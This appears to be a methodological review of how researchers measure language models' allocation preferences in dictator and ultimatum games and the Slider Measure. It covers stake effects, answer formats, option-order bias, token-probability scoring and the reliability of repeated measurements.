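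A stable preference could produce some dependence on the stake. Suppose that an extra rupee matters less to somebody who already has a lot. With W for the decider's wealth, R for the recipient's wealth, T for the pot, g for the gift and w for the weight on the recipient, the decider might maximise

ln(W + T − g) + w × ln(R + g)

The best share to give is then

g/T = w/(1 + w) + (wW − R)/((1 + w)T)

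with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at that limit. Take a decider with 493 rupees and a weight of 0.5. If the recipient has nothing, the decider gives away all of a 20-rupee pot, 42% of 2,000 rupees and 33% of 200,000. If the recipient also has 493 rupees, the shares are 0%, 25% and 33%. The same preference can therefore produce a falling or a rising pattern, depending on an assumption about the recipient that the prompt leaves open.

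In this model, however, the share can't fall and then rise as the pot grows. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both showed that pattern, giving the smallest share at 2,000 rupees, and Kimi K1.5's share changed direction at every step. These results count against a simple preference over final wealth. They could come from habits with particular numbers or from how each model weighed the prompt's advice to give the minimum, but the published results don't show which.

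The ultimatum offers were no more regular. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered about 9% of the smallest pot, 39% of the next two and 10% of the largest. GPT-5.1 offered between 42% and 50% throughout. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the stakes rose, from 5.9% down to almost nothing. Polachek and colleagues suggest that this model can take the value of the stakes into account.

Much of that decline has a simpler explanation. The smallest positive whole-rupee offer is 5% of a 20-rupee pot but only 0.5% of a 200-rupee pot, so a model that always offers 1 rupee appears to become less generous as the pot grows. Kimi K1.5 always offered 1 rupee at the two lowest stakes. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average offers were only about 1 rupee at the lowest stake, 3 at the next and 6 at 2,000 rupees, so its falling share may mostly reflect a habit of offering almost nothing. Reporting amounts alongside shares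 would make such cases easy to spot.

### Telling the model that it already has money

In the original experiment, some participants had earned an average of 493 rupees in an earlier task, which did not significantly affect their offers. Under the main ultimatum prompt of Polachek and colleagues, nine of the ten models offered less when told they had 493 rupees than when told they had nothing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers did not change. Their regression implies that GPT-4's offer fell from about 29% of the pot to 16%, and Kimi K1.5's from about 9% to 1%.

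This may be because a proposer with savings can better afford a refusal and so risks a lower offer, even though we might expect richer people to be more generous. The dictator game would help separate this effect from generosity, because the recipient can't refuse. In the preference model above, extra wealth never lowers a dictator's gift. The researchers also varied wealth in the dictator game, but their published wealth regressions cover only the ultimatum game.

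Sonnet 4.5 gave away an average of 35% in the dictator game at 20,000 rupees. The spread of its gifts is exactly what 150 gifts of 20% and 150 gifts of 50% would produce, and the experiment collected 150 replies at each wealth level. Changing the wealth sentence therefore probably moved every reply from one of these figures to the other, in which case no reply gave 35%.

The comparison with people is also inexact. Participants who hadn't earned money in the earlier task still had whatever they owned at home, whereas the prompt gave the model "0 Rupees in wealth", which describes somebody destitute. The size of the pot matters too, since 493 rupees is almost 25 times the smallest pot but only about 0.2% of the largest. The design above therefore includes one prompt that leaves wealth out, and the other prompts set it as a multiple of the pot.

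### Why Cook and colleagues found no effect of pot size

Cook and colleagues also varied the pot, but concluded that its size did not meaningfully influence any model's offers. The two studies have no models in common, and models answer with a proportion in one and an amount in the other. A model can answer 0.5 without taking the size of the pot into account, but to offer half of 20,000 rupees as an amount, it has to work out 10,000. If a model tends to give the same number whatever the pot, it will look insensitive to stakes when asked for a proportion. It can look highly sensitive when asked for an amount, because the same amount is a smaller share of a larger pot.

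The instructions may also matter. The prompts of Polachek and colleagues advise giving the minimum, which conflicts with any tendency to split equally. If the two are nearly balanced, a small difference such as an extra zero could change the answer. The first-person prompt of Cook and colleagues contains no such advice, so there is less to steer the model away from an equal split.

Their statistical method could also miss an effect, because it fits a straight line to pot size, and a straight line poorly describes a share that falls and then recovers. If we plot GPT-5.1's five dictator averages against the logarithm of the stake, the best-fitting line falls by only about 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase, although the averages differ by up to 34 points. A straight line can also show a steady decline where there isn't one. Opus 4.1's ultimatum offers have almost the same downward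 slope as the human ones, but they rose from 23% to 37% before dropping to 8%.

The printed coefficients are hard to interpret because they show the effect of a single dollar, rounded to three decimals. A coefficient of 0.0004 would appear as 0.000, but the offer would still differ by 20 percentage points between a $10 pot and a $510 pot. Cook and colleagues print prompts with pots of $510 and $1,000,000 but don't state the full range of pot sizes.

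Other evidence supports the conclusion that pot size has little effect for Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.1. The model's role explains so much of the variation in their answers that pot size can't have mattered much. This may not hold under other wordings. In one of the two versions that disguised the task as a landlord scenario, three of the five models tested chose a proportionally smaller rent reduction when the rent was higher.

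Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the answer format by running both prompts on the same models at the same stakes and asking for an amount in half the runs and a proportion in the other half.

### Changing only the label or the numeral

Einwiller and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on currency labels: they found a gap between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their result covers only one model and one unusual currency, and no published allocation experiment appears to have compared ordinary currencies with points while holding value constant.

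Comparing separate studies doesn't isolate the effect of currency. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, GPT-4o gave $50 out of $100 in all 100 dictator game runs. In a study by Polachek and colleagues, the same version gave 43% of 2,000 rupees, but the amount and the instructions also differed. The unit can also vary alongside other conditions within a study. Cook and colleagues use dollars in their first-person prompt, give a number with no unit in their player prompt, and mention points in their adviser prompt, so some of the differences between roles could come from the unit.

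There is better evidence that the numeral can matter by itself, although it comes from a game with a second active player. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and asked each player to minimise its penalties. The researchers multiplied every penalty by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Grok 4.20 nevertheless cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37% and 45%.

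The largest changes came at the low end of the range, where the prompt contains penalties such as 0.06. The models may have been responding to the small quantities or to the decimal notation, and Han and colleagues caution that they can't distinguish the two with their design. An allocation study could test the effect of notation by describing the same pot as "0.50 dollars" in some prompts and "50 cents" in others. For the main measurement, pots that divide into whole numbers are safer.

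The scale also changed the effect of the persona. When every penalty was 1 or less, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more after reading "You are selfish" than after reading "You are cooperative." At larger scales, the order reversed. A persona or system prompt tested at only one stake could therefore have the opposite effect at other stakes.

### Why a stable share may not be a preference

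Cook and colleagues call the models' preferences consistent because the offers don't depend on the size of the pot. This is a reasonable requirement for someone who cares only about relative shares, but it is very easy to meet. A model that answers 50% to every question about division meets it, and so does one that always gives nothing.

GPT-4's dictator gifts varied by only about 2 percentage points across the five stakes, but its ultimatum offers from the same pots rose from 17% to 32% and then fell back to 20%. Changing beliefs about refusals could explain some of the variation in offers. The steady dictator gifts could reflect a firm preference for equality, but a default of splitting equally unless something in the prompt overrides it would explain them just as well.

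A better test is to vary the size of the pot in Zhang and colleagues' prompt, where the recipient gets only a quarter of what the model gives, so payoffs are equal when the model gives 80%. A model that equalizes payoffs should give $80 out of $100 and $800 out of $1,000, while one that follows a 50% rule will give $50 and $500. Both give the same share whatever the size of the pot, but only the first takes the payoffs into account.

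Consistency scores don't solve the problem either. In the budget tasks described above, GPT-4o scored 0.994 out of 1 when dividing points with another agent, where 1 means that a single set of preferences could explain every choice. A model that ignored the exchange rates and gave away exactly 50 of its 100 points in every round would score 1, because its choices would match those of someone who always wants to spend half the budget on each party. To detect the habit, the researcher has to check whether the division of points across the 25 choices changes with the exchange rate.

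## Choosing the answer format and the order of options

A model can express a gift of $30 out of $100 as the amount given (30), the amount kept (70), a proportion (0.3), or option 4 in a list that rises from zero in steps of $10. All four answers describe the same allocation, but each format requires the model to do something different and can lead to different errors. With a list, the order of the options can also change a model's score even when the payoffs stay the same.

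### What each format demands

| Format | What the model must do | Typical error | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given | Subtract to find its own payoff | Answers with the amount it keeps | A gift of $30 becomes $70 |
| Amount kept | Subtract to find the recipient's payoff | Answers with the amount it gives | A gift of $30 becomes $70 |
| Proportion | Convert between shares and money | Writes 40 for 0.40 | An invalid reply, or the whole pot if the software caps values at 1 |
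| Numbered menu | Compare the pairs and find the number of the best one | Writes a payoff, or picks by position | The wrong option, or a score that depends on the order |
| Structured output with a rationale | Keep the choice and the explanation consistent | Explains one allocation and records another | A valid choice that contradicts the explanation |
| First-token probabilities | Answer at once, without working | Starts with a word instead of an answer | A precise score based on very little probability |

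Prompts can reduce confusion between the amount given and the amount kept by defining both, as in the altruism study by Zhang and colleagues. *BehaviorBench* (2026) lets the model write a sentence but asks it to put the amount it gives in square brackets, so that software can extract the right number.

Swaps affect the average in a predictable way. Suppose the true average gift is a share m of the pot, and a fraction q of replies, unrelated to the size of the gift, swap the two amounts. Then

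recorded average = m + q(1 − 2m)

If one reply in ten swaps the amounts kept and given, an average gift of 20% becomes 26%. Swaps pull averages towards half, and they don't change the results of a model that already gives half. Checking that the two amounts add up to the pot doesn't detect swaps, because the total stays the same.

When a prompt asks for a proportion, the unit of the reply can be unclear. Software can fairly safely read 40 as 40%, but 1 could mean 1% or the whole pot. When the prompt asks for dollars, 0.5 is a valid gift of 50 cents, although the model may have meant half. Requiring a unit in the answer, such as "$40" or "40%", prevents most of these errors.

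A numbered menu can remove the arithmetic by printing both payoffs, but the model has to translate the pair it chooses into a label. Numeric labels can also be confused with payoffs. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so if a model starts to write the payoff 85, software that reads only the first token will record option 8. Labelling the options with letters avoids this error.

Prompts adapted from human experiments can also contain instructions that a model can't follow. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) presents 15 allocation decisions with nine options each and asks the participant to answer "by moving the slider". It then asks for only the number of the chosen allocation and gives 3 as an example. A model can probably work out what to do, but the example might make it more likely to choose option 3.

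A model's rationale makes some errors visible. In their 2023 Slider study, Zhang and colleagues told a model to adopt an altruistic value system. In one reply, on the item where every option gives the chooser 85 coins, the model chose option E (85, 50) and described this as "allocating 85 coins to the other participant and only 50 to myself". It had swapped the two payoffs, even though the prompt stated which was which.

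The swap doesn't fully explain the choice. If the other party got 85 coins in every option, an altruist would have no reason to turn down option A, which gives both parties 85. The model had also just named an equal division as its goal. Without the model's explanation, a researcher would see only the letter E, and the model would appear to withhold 35 coins from the other party for no gain.

The same study used ChatGPT to extract the chosen letter from each reply, with a reported accuracy of nearly 100%. But an accurate extractor would still record E when the explanation doesn't match E's payoffs, so researchers would have to check for that mismatch separately.

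A model writes from left to right, so its rationale can also influence its choice if it comes first, but can only justify the choice if it comes afterwards. A study that puts the rationale first in one condition and last in another is therefore comparing reasoning with immediate answers, as well as two layouts.

Discarding invalid replies creates uncertainty in any format. Einwiller and colleagues describe their 100 observations per model and setting as an upper limit because some replies may be invalid. Suppose a model gives 50% on average in 80 valid replies and the other 20 are invalid. If those 20 had been valid, the average over all 100 could have been anywhere from 40% to 60%. The width of this range equals the share of invalid replies, so a study should report that share for each model and condition.

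### Reading the answer from token probabilities

Researchers can read the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers instead of sampling many replies. Saponara and colleagues did this for the SVO Slider Measure. For each item, they took the probability of each digit from 1 to 9 being the first token of the reply and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. They then multiplied across the six items to get the probability of each of the 531,441 possible sets of answers. Since each set has its own angle, this gives a distribution of scores for each model.

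The multiplication assumes that the six answers are independent. This is reasonable if the model answers each item in a separate conversation, because it has no record of its other answers. It would not be reasonable for a person filling in one questionnaire.

Another limitation is that Saponara and colleagues used only the five most likely tokens, so at least four of the nine options had no measured probability. This makes little difference if the model is almost certain of its answer. If all five tokens are valid options, none of the other four options can be more likely than the fifth token. The missing options therefore have a combined probability of at most 0.004 when the fifth token has a probability of 0.001, but up to 0.4 when it has a probability of 0.1.

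Rescaling can hide a more serious problem. Suppose a model assigns 0.02 to "1", 0.01 to "9" and 0.97 to "I", the beginning of a sentence such as "I would choose". After rescaling, the model appears to choose option 1 two thirds of the time, but that figure rests on only 3% of the probability. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, define a completeness index that would reveal this:

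completeness = sum of P(i) over all options i on the menu

The index would be 0.03 in this example. Allocation studies that rescale probabilities should report it alongside the score.

Buchanan and Foster also give an economic interpretation of token probabilities. A model computes an internal score u for every possible token, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. At temperature τ, any two options satisfy

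ln(P(i)/P(j)) = (u(i) − u(j))/τ

Economists use the same formula when they assume that people choose the option whose value plus some random noise is highest. The logit therefore corresponds to the option's value, and researchers can read it directly in models whose internal computation they can inspect.

However, the logit belongs to a label, such as "1", so it can also reflect a tendency to favour that label or its place in the list. Buchanan and Foster found this problem when they asked twelve models to choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected clearly worse ones, but moving an option within the menu could change its measured value. Because the move mainly changed the strength of the preference, it affected the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

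Choosers are often nearly indifferent between options in the Slider Measure. In the first item, all nine options total 150 or 151 points, so a chooser who wants the largest total has almost no reason to prefer one over another. A selfish chooser is indifferent among all the options in the fifth item. In either case, a slight preference for a position could decide the answer.

Researchers can measure that preference by giving every option the same payoffs. If all nine are (75, 75), a model whose choices depend only on payoffs should assign them equal probabilities. Any consistent departure must come from the labels or their positions.

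### Reversing the options in the Slider Measure

Saponara and colleagues tested the effect of option order. They gave the Slider Measure to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-31B and the 27- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. They chose models whose reasoning they could switch off and whose token probabilities they could read. The prompt printed both payoffs for each option and asked for a single number, without an explanation.

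Saponara and colleagues tested each model under two system prompts. In one, they told the model it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and asked for the choice it most preferred. In the other, they told it that it was an expert in predicting human decisions and asked what a participant would most prefer. They used each prompt with the nine options in standard order and in reversed order, giving four conditions per model.

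Reversing the order of the options lowered the mean angle on average, so the models looked less prosocial even though the allocations were the same. The angle fell for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano but rose for GPT-5.4. Saponara and colleagues plot the means without listing them, so the exact size of the changes is hard to judge.

The table shows how a preference for certain positions would affect the score, using a respondent that always picks the same position in the standard order. We calculated these figures from the printed payoffs, as Saponara and colleagues don't report them.

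| Position always chosen | Mean to self | Mean to other | Angle | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 66.7 | 30.5° | Cooperative |
| 2 | 78.7 | 65.3 | 28.1° | Cooperative |
| 3 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 26.8° | Cooperative |
| 4 | 79.5 | 63.5 | 24.6° | Cooperative |
| 5 | 80.3 | 62.8 | 22.9° | Cooperative |
| 6 | 80.5 | 61.5 | 20.7° | Individualist |
| 7 | 80.8 | 60.5 | 18.8° | Individualist |
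| 8 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 17.1° | Individualist |
| 9 | 81.7 | 58.3 | 14.7° | Individualist |

The angle falls by about 2° with each step down the list. If the options are reversed, a model that always picks the first one therefore moves from the top row to the bottom row, because the first option is now the original ninth.

A weaker position bias has a smaller effect in the same direction. Suppose a model usually chooses the smallest gap between the two parties' payoffs, which would give an angle of 37.5° if it always did so, but picks the first option regardless of the payoffs 20% of the time. The angle of its average payoffs is 36.3° in the standard order and 33.7° in the reversed order. With the same bias, a selfish model that would otherwise score 7.8° would score 11.4° in the standard order and 8.9° in the reversed order.

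A bias towards early options thus fits the average result that Saponara and colleagues found, and a bias towards late options would fit GPT-5.4's result. But this doesn't prove that position bias caused either result. Reversing the order also changes which allocation the model reads first, and the model may compare the others with that one. Reversal also gives every allocation except the middle one a new number, so it can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the label "1".

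Position might also matter only when the payoffs leave a model indifferent. For example, a model might always follow its preferences but choose the first option when there is a tie.

- If it is selfish, its angle falls from 7.8° to −7.8° under reversal, because its answer to the fifth item changes from (85, 85) to (85, 15).
- If it wants the largest total and treats the one-point differences in the first item as ties, its angle rises from 37.1° to 52.9°, because its answer to that item changes from (100, 50) to (50, 100).

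The same habit can therefore lower one model's score and raise another's, depending on their preferences. None of the eight models fully showed either pattern, since their mean angles all lay between 8° and 37°.

That range covers the most common scores in the human sample, but this is weak evidence that the models weighed the payoffs as people do. Always choosing the option in any one of the positions in the table also gives a score within the range, and so does choosing at random (22.7°).

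Order effects also don't seem to be limited to models with poor comprehension. GPT-5.4 Nano did badly on the separate comprehension test for the Centipede Game, while Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 did well, but reversing the options changed the scores of all three. Better comprehension may not remove this source of error from a measure that is supposed to depend little on capability.

### Choosing as a participant or predicting one

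The prediction prompt tended to produce higher angles than the participant prompt. Most models changed little, but in the standard order GPT-5.4 was self-interested when it chose as a participant and prosocial when it predicted a participant's choices.

Saponara and colleagues treat this as evidence that the scores depend on the task and don't reflect stable, human-like preferences. The order effect supports that conclusion better than the prompt effect does, because reversing the options leaves the question unchanged, whereas predicting a choice is a different task from making one.

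GPT-5.4's predictions were reasonable. The two most common scores in the human sample, 35° and 37°, were both in the cooperative range and together accounted for 29% of participants. A good forecaster should therefore often predict cooperative choices, whatever it would choose for itself.

The small changes in the other models are also ambiguous. These models may have preferences close to what they expect from people, or they may have been predicting people under both prompts, since casting a model as a participant in a behavioural experiment could lead it to imitate a human participant. A researcher could test this by adding a third prompt that asks for the model's own choice and doesn't mention participants or experiments.

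### Immediate answers and reasoning

Because Saponara and colleagues switched reasoning off, their results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Such a model can compare all nine pairs and detect a swap, but it can also develop an argument about fairness.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) compared immediate answers with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing before it answers. The study used the dictator game and six other games, and described each in 40 ways without changing the payoffs. The main comparison covered GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama 3.1 models.

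They tested whether behaviour under some descriptions predicts behaviour under another. For each game, they fitted one regression to choices from a group of descriptions and another to choices from a new description. They then used both to predict choices under the new description and measured how much the predictions differed using total variation distance, which is 0 when the predictions match and at most 1.

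The average distance in the dictator game was 0.525, compared with 0.052 in a game about choosing lotteries. Reasoning reduced the average across all games from 0.373 to 0.326, but it increased the distance in the dictator game by 0.012. For Gemma-3-12B, that increase was 0.121. By contrast, reasoning reduced the distance by 0.265 in games where the prompt gave an explicit table of payoffs for two players.

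Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can focus a model on the payoffs or amplify the effect of the story around them. This would explain the contrast, since a model can work through a payoff table by calculation, while a request to share money leads it to arguments about fairness that vary with the description.

However, their statistic can count two predicted gifts that differ by only a few cents as completely different if they fall into separate bins. We therefore can't tell from the result how much the gifts changed, or whether reasoning made the models more generous. The format may also be a problem, because Dong and colleagues used another model to extract the final choice from each reply and dropped replies it couldn't interpret. Longer replies may fail this step more often, in which case the two conditions would lose different kinds of answers.

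Evidence from other tasks suggests that reasoning before answering can change how consistent and how generous models are. *Sparks of Rationality* found that models followed basic rules of consistent choice more often when they could reason first. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of runs of a public goods game when it answered immediately, but in only 33% when it used 15 steps of reasoning.

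The large drop may not carry over to allocation tasks. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to contribute to a shared fund, and it takes some thought to see that keeping the money pays better. In a dictator game, keeping everything obviously earns the most, so a model has less to work out by reasoning.

No published study seems to have compared immediate answers on the Slider Measure with answers given after reasoning. The most useful comparison would include both option orders. If reasoning removed the order effect, many of the immediate answers probably came from a habit or a failure to compare the options. If the effect remained, the model's written reasoning might show how it arrived at different allocations under the two orders.

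### Printing both payoffs or leaving them to the model

Researchers also don't seem to have tested whether printing the payoffs changes the answers. The Slider Measure prints them and a typical dictator prompt doesn't, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect.

The difference should matter more when the arithmetic is harder. The altruism study includes a prompt in which the recipient gets four times what the model gives up, instead of a quarter. Equal payoffs then require an answer of 20, which leaves each party with $80, while an answer of 50 gives the recipient $200 and the model $50. A model that answered 50 as an equal split, without doing the calculation, would look very generous.

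To test this, a researcher could offer the answers 0 to 100, in steps of 10, in two lists. One list would show only the amounts the model could give up, with the rule stated above it. The other would also show both final payoffs next to each amount. The options, labels and order would be the same, so if the model answered 50 with the first list and 20 with the second, that would suggest it hadn't worked out the payoffs by itself.

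The printed payoffs could also draw the model's attention to inequality. Asking the model to calculate the payoffs in a separate conversation helps distinguish this explanation from misunderstanding. If it can't calculate them, misunderstanding is more likely. If it calculates them correctly but still changes its answer when it sees them, attention is a better explanation, although the model may not have done the calculation when it made its choice.

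### Item order and carry-over

In a Slider experiment, the researcher chooses the order of the nine options within each item and the order of the six items. The order of the items can affect a model's answers only if the model can see other items while it answers, either because all six are in one prompt or because the researcher asks them one after another in the same conversation.

The 2023 Slider study used a single conversation, so the model's earlier replies stayed in the prompt. The first item always gives the chooser 85, so the model could be generous without reducing its own payoff. If it chose (85, 85) and explained that equality mattered, that explanation would still be in the prompt when it reached items where an equal split reduced its own payoff. It might then choose equally to stay consistent, even if it would have chosen differently in a fresh conversation.

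Carry-over makes six answers from one conversation less informative than six independent answers, because the last five may partly repeat the first. It can also make a model appear to have a stable preference. If the first answer is chosen almost at random and shapes the rest, the six answers will agree within each conversation but differ between conversations.

In another part of their experiment, Saponara and colleagues put six Slider answers in the system prompt, presented them as the model's own, and told it to act accordingly in the Centipede Game. More prosocial answers generally made models less likely to stop the game and take the larger share. This shows that models can use earlier allocation choices as a guide, but not how strongly those choices would affect them without an explicit instruction to follow them.

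A researcher could measure carry-over from one answer to the next by writing the first exchange in advance. Half the conversations would begin with a generous answer to the first item and half with a selfish one, and all would continue with the same second item. Any reliable difference in the second answer must come from carry-over. Changing only the order of the items would not show this as clearly, because a fixed tendency to be more generous at the start of a conversation, like the one three older models showed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, could produce a similar pattern.

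### Designing the questions

Asking each item in a fresh conversation prevents carry-over, so the order of the items doesn't matter. For the main measurement, each option should show both payoffs under clear names, such as "you get" and "the other participant gets". The option labels should be ones the model can't confuse with amounts of money. The researcher should save the complete reply.

Reversing the options is a good start, but it can't detect a preference for the middle. A model that always picks option 5 gets the same payoffs in both orders, so it passes the reversal test with a score of 22.9°. Shuffling the options would expose this preference, but it also breaks up the steady progression of payoffs, which may make the pairs harder to compare and cause more careless answers.

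Rotating the options is a useful compromise. The researcher moves the first option to the end of the list and repeats this until every allocation has appeared in every position. This takes nine versions of each item and keeps most neighbouring options together. Adding a few fully shuffled versions would show whether the progression affects the answers.

Averaging over the orders doesn't remove position bias. Over the nine rotations, a model that always picks the same position chooses each allocation once and gets an average angle of 22.7°, the same as a random respondent. A partial bias pulls a model's score towards that value, making prosocial models look less prosocial and selfish ones less selfish. Researchers should report the results for each order as well as the average, and record how often the model chooses the same allocation when its position changes.

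## Repeating the measurement and estimating its reliability

Testing several wordings, stakes and option orders quickly uses up the available queries, so a researcher has to decide what to repeat and how often. Sending the same prompt 100 times is often a poor choice, though the easiest, because it measures one source of error very precisely and leaves out the others.

### Four ways to repeat a measurement

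| Repetition | What stays the same | What a different result could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, new sample | Prompt, settings and model | Random sampling |
| Paraphrase | Payoffs, role and model | Sensitivity to wording |
| Parallel instrument | The model and the preference under study | The tasks make different demands |
| Later version of the model | Prompt and settings | The model has changed |

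*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines test-retest reliability for models as consistency across independent runs of one prompt with the same settings. Parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Independent runs can differ because of random sampling, tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic, or an update that the company didn't announce. After such an update, the researcher is testing a different model without knowing it.

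A paraphrase has to keep the payoffs, the roles and the question the same. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote ten paraphrases of each of 23 general questions and compared the answers with choices in specific scenarios. On questions about equality and fairness, the probability of following a given principle shifted by an average of 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the scenarios introduced new roles and facts, so a shift could be a sensible response to the new information. Sampling noise also inflates these averages, because they are averages of absolute differences, which can't cancel out.

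### Why identical replies can still be unreliable

At a temperature of zero, a model usually gives the same reply every time. If it gives away $50 in all of 100 runs, the standard error is zero, but this shows only how the model answers that one prompt. Einwiller and colleagues found the gap between "BTC" and "Bitcoin" by trying both labels, and repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed it.

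A temperature of zero can also exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose that at a temperature of 1.0, a model gives either $0 or $50 out of $100, and the probability of $50 ranges from 45% to 55% depending on the wording. The average gift then ranges from $22.50 to $27.50. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the more likely amount, so the gift is $0 under some wordings and $50 under others.

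Raising the temperature doesn't replace testing other wordings. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models whether they would give part of an endowment to a partner or keep it. They tested one model at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, and the results were identical in every condition.

Researchers should also make sure that each reply is newly generated. If their software returns a saved reply whenever it receives the same prompt, 100 samples of that prompt contain only one observation. Adding a unique identifier to each prompt prevents this but changes the prompt slightly, so it is better to turn off caching where possible.

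### Reliability as a share of the variance

Generalizability theory is a statistical method that estimates how much of a measurement's error comes from each source, such as raters, test items or occasions, whereas classical test theory treats all error as a single quantity (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

For a dictator game, suppose that every model answers the same set of wordings several times, and its score is the average share it gives. The reliability of that score is

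reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MW/n_W + V_R/(n_W × n_R))

- V_M is the variance between models in the share they would give on average over all suitable wordings.
- V_MW is the variance that arises because a wording affects some models differently from others.
- V_R is the variance between replies by one model to one prompt.
- n_W is the number of wordings, and n_R is the number of replies to each wording.

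The denominator is the total variance of the averaged scores, so reliability is the proportion of that variance that reflects lasting differences between models.

The formula leaves out the effect of a wording that makes every model 5 percentage points more generous, because the gaps between models stay the same. That effect would still bias a comparison with the human average of about 28%.

Take an invented example in which V_M is 0.040, V_MW is 0.020 and V_R is 0.005. These correspond to standard deviations of about 20, 14 and 7 percentage points. With one wording sampled 100 times,

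reliability = 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.020 + 0.00005) ≈ 0.67

With ten wordings sampled ten times each,

reliability = 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.002 + 0.00005) ≈ 0.95

Both designs use 100 queries per model. In the first, collecting more replies can't raise the reliability above 0.67, because resampling doesn't reduce the 0.020 variance that comes from the wording.

### Spending a query budget

The table shows other ways to spend the budget, using the same invented variances.

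| Wordings | Replies per wording | Queries per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |

In this invented example, two queries with different wordings give a more reliable measurement than 100 queries with the same wording. Whatever the numbers, if the total number of queries (n_W × n_R) is fixed, the resampling term stays the same, so adding wordings can only raise the reliability. The gain is small if wording has little effect on the answers.

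Writing good wordings takes more effort than drawing extra samples, since each wording must offer the same payoffs and needs its own comprehension check. The wordings should differ about as much as the prompts that other researchers might reasonably write. Ten prompts that differ only in punctuation would make the estimate of V_MW too small.

A pilot study can estimate the three variances, provided that every model answers every wording at least twice.

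1. For each combination of model and wording, compute the variance between replies. The average of these variances estimates V_R.
2. Compute the average reply for each combination. Remove the model's overall average and the wording's overall average, then add back the grand average. Square and sum what remains, divide by (models − 1) × (wordings − 1), and subtract V_R/n_R. The result estimates V_MW.
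3. Compute the variance between the models' overall averages and subtract the two error terms in the formula. The result estimates V_M.

The last estimate is rough because it is based on only ten models. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the estimated variance between ten averages has a standard error nearly half as large as the variance itself. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which applies generalizability theory to the brands that models recommend, addresses this uncertainty by resampling its data 2,000 times to obtain an interval for the coefficient.

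Whether variance is signal or error depends on what is being compared. The formula in that study measures differences between prompts, so a prompt that affects models differently adds error, and sampling more models reduces it. In an allocation study, the differences of interest are between models, so sampling more wordings reduces the error.

Published allocation experiments differ widely in how many wordings they use and how often they repeat each one. Einwiller and colleagues used ten neutral wordings ten times each, the design with a reliability of 0.95 in the invented example. Polachek and colleagues collected 150 replies to one wording in each condition. Their standard errors of less than 2 percentage points therefore reflect the precision of the averages for those prompts, but a paraphrase could have produced a very different average.

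The dictator task in *Sparks of Rationality* used several equivalent templates for each whole-dollar pot from $5 to $15, with reasoning switched on for some models and off for others. Using several templates makes the results less dependent on any one of them. But the main outcomes are the mean gift and the mean share over all trials, which don't show how much the results varied between templates.

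Varying the pot also adds some variation unrelated to preferences. A model that splits evenly but rounds down to a whole dollar gives 40% of $5 and 50% of $6. Its average over the eleven pots is 46.9%, and it would be 53.1% if the model rounded up.

Pooling replies can also make a habit look like indifference. In another task from that study, models chose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds. Olmo3-7B Instruct at first seemed neutral between the two, but it was mostly choosing based on the order in which they appeared, which was random. Researchers who randomise the order of options should record it with each reply, because otherwise a completely predictable habit will look like noise.

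### Why similar models lower the coefficient

Reliability also depends on which models are in the study. Suppose every model gives close to half, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between models and a measurement error of 1 point. Both variances are 0.0001, so the reliability is only 0.5, although the researcher still knows each model's average gift to within about 2 points. If the standard deviation between models were 20 points, the same measurement error would give a reliability above 0.99.

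A low reliability coefficient may only mean that the models are too similar to rank. This could realistically happen, since most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested centred on an even split.

Conversely, one unusual model can make the reliability high even when the other models don't differ. Suppose nine models would give exactly 50% on average and the tenth would give nothing. The variance between the ten models is then 0.025, and with the error from the ten-by-ten design above, the reliability is 0.92.

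Studies should therefore also report the standard error of measurement, which is the square root of the two error terms in the formula:

standard error of measurement = √(V_MW/n_W + V_R/(n_W × n_R))

In the first invented example, this is about 14 percentage points for one wording sampled 100 times and 4.5 points for ten wordings sampled ten times each. These figures don't depend on how much the models differ. The first design can't distinguish two models that differ by 5 points, and the second can't do so with much confidence.

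Neither statistic can distinguish a preference from a habit that persists across all the wordings, such as always answering 50.

### Human retests of the Slider Measure

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, gave the Slider Measure to 46 people twice, one week apart. The angles from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.915, and 41 people (89%) fell into the same category both times.

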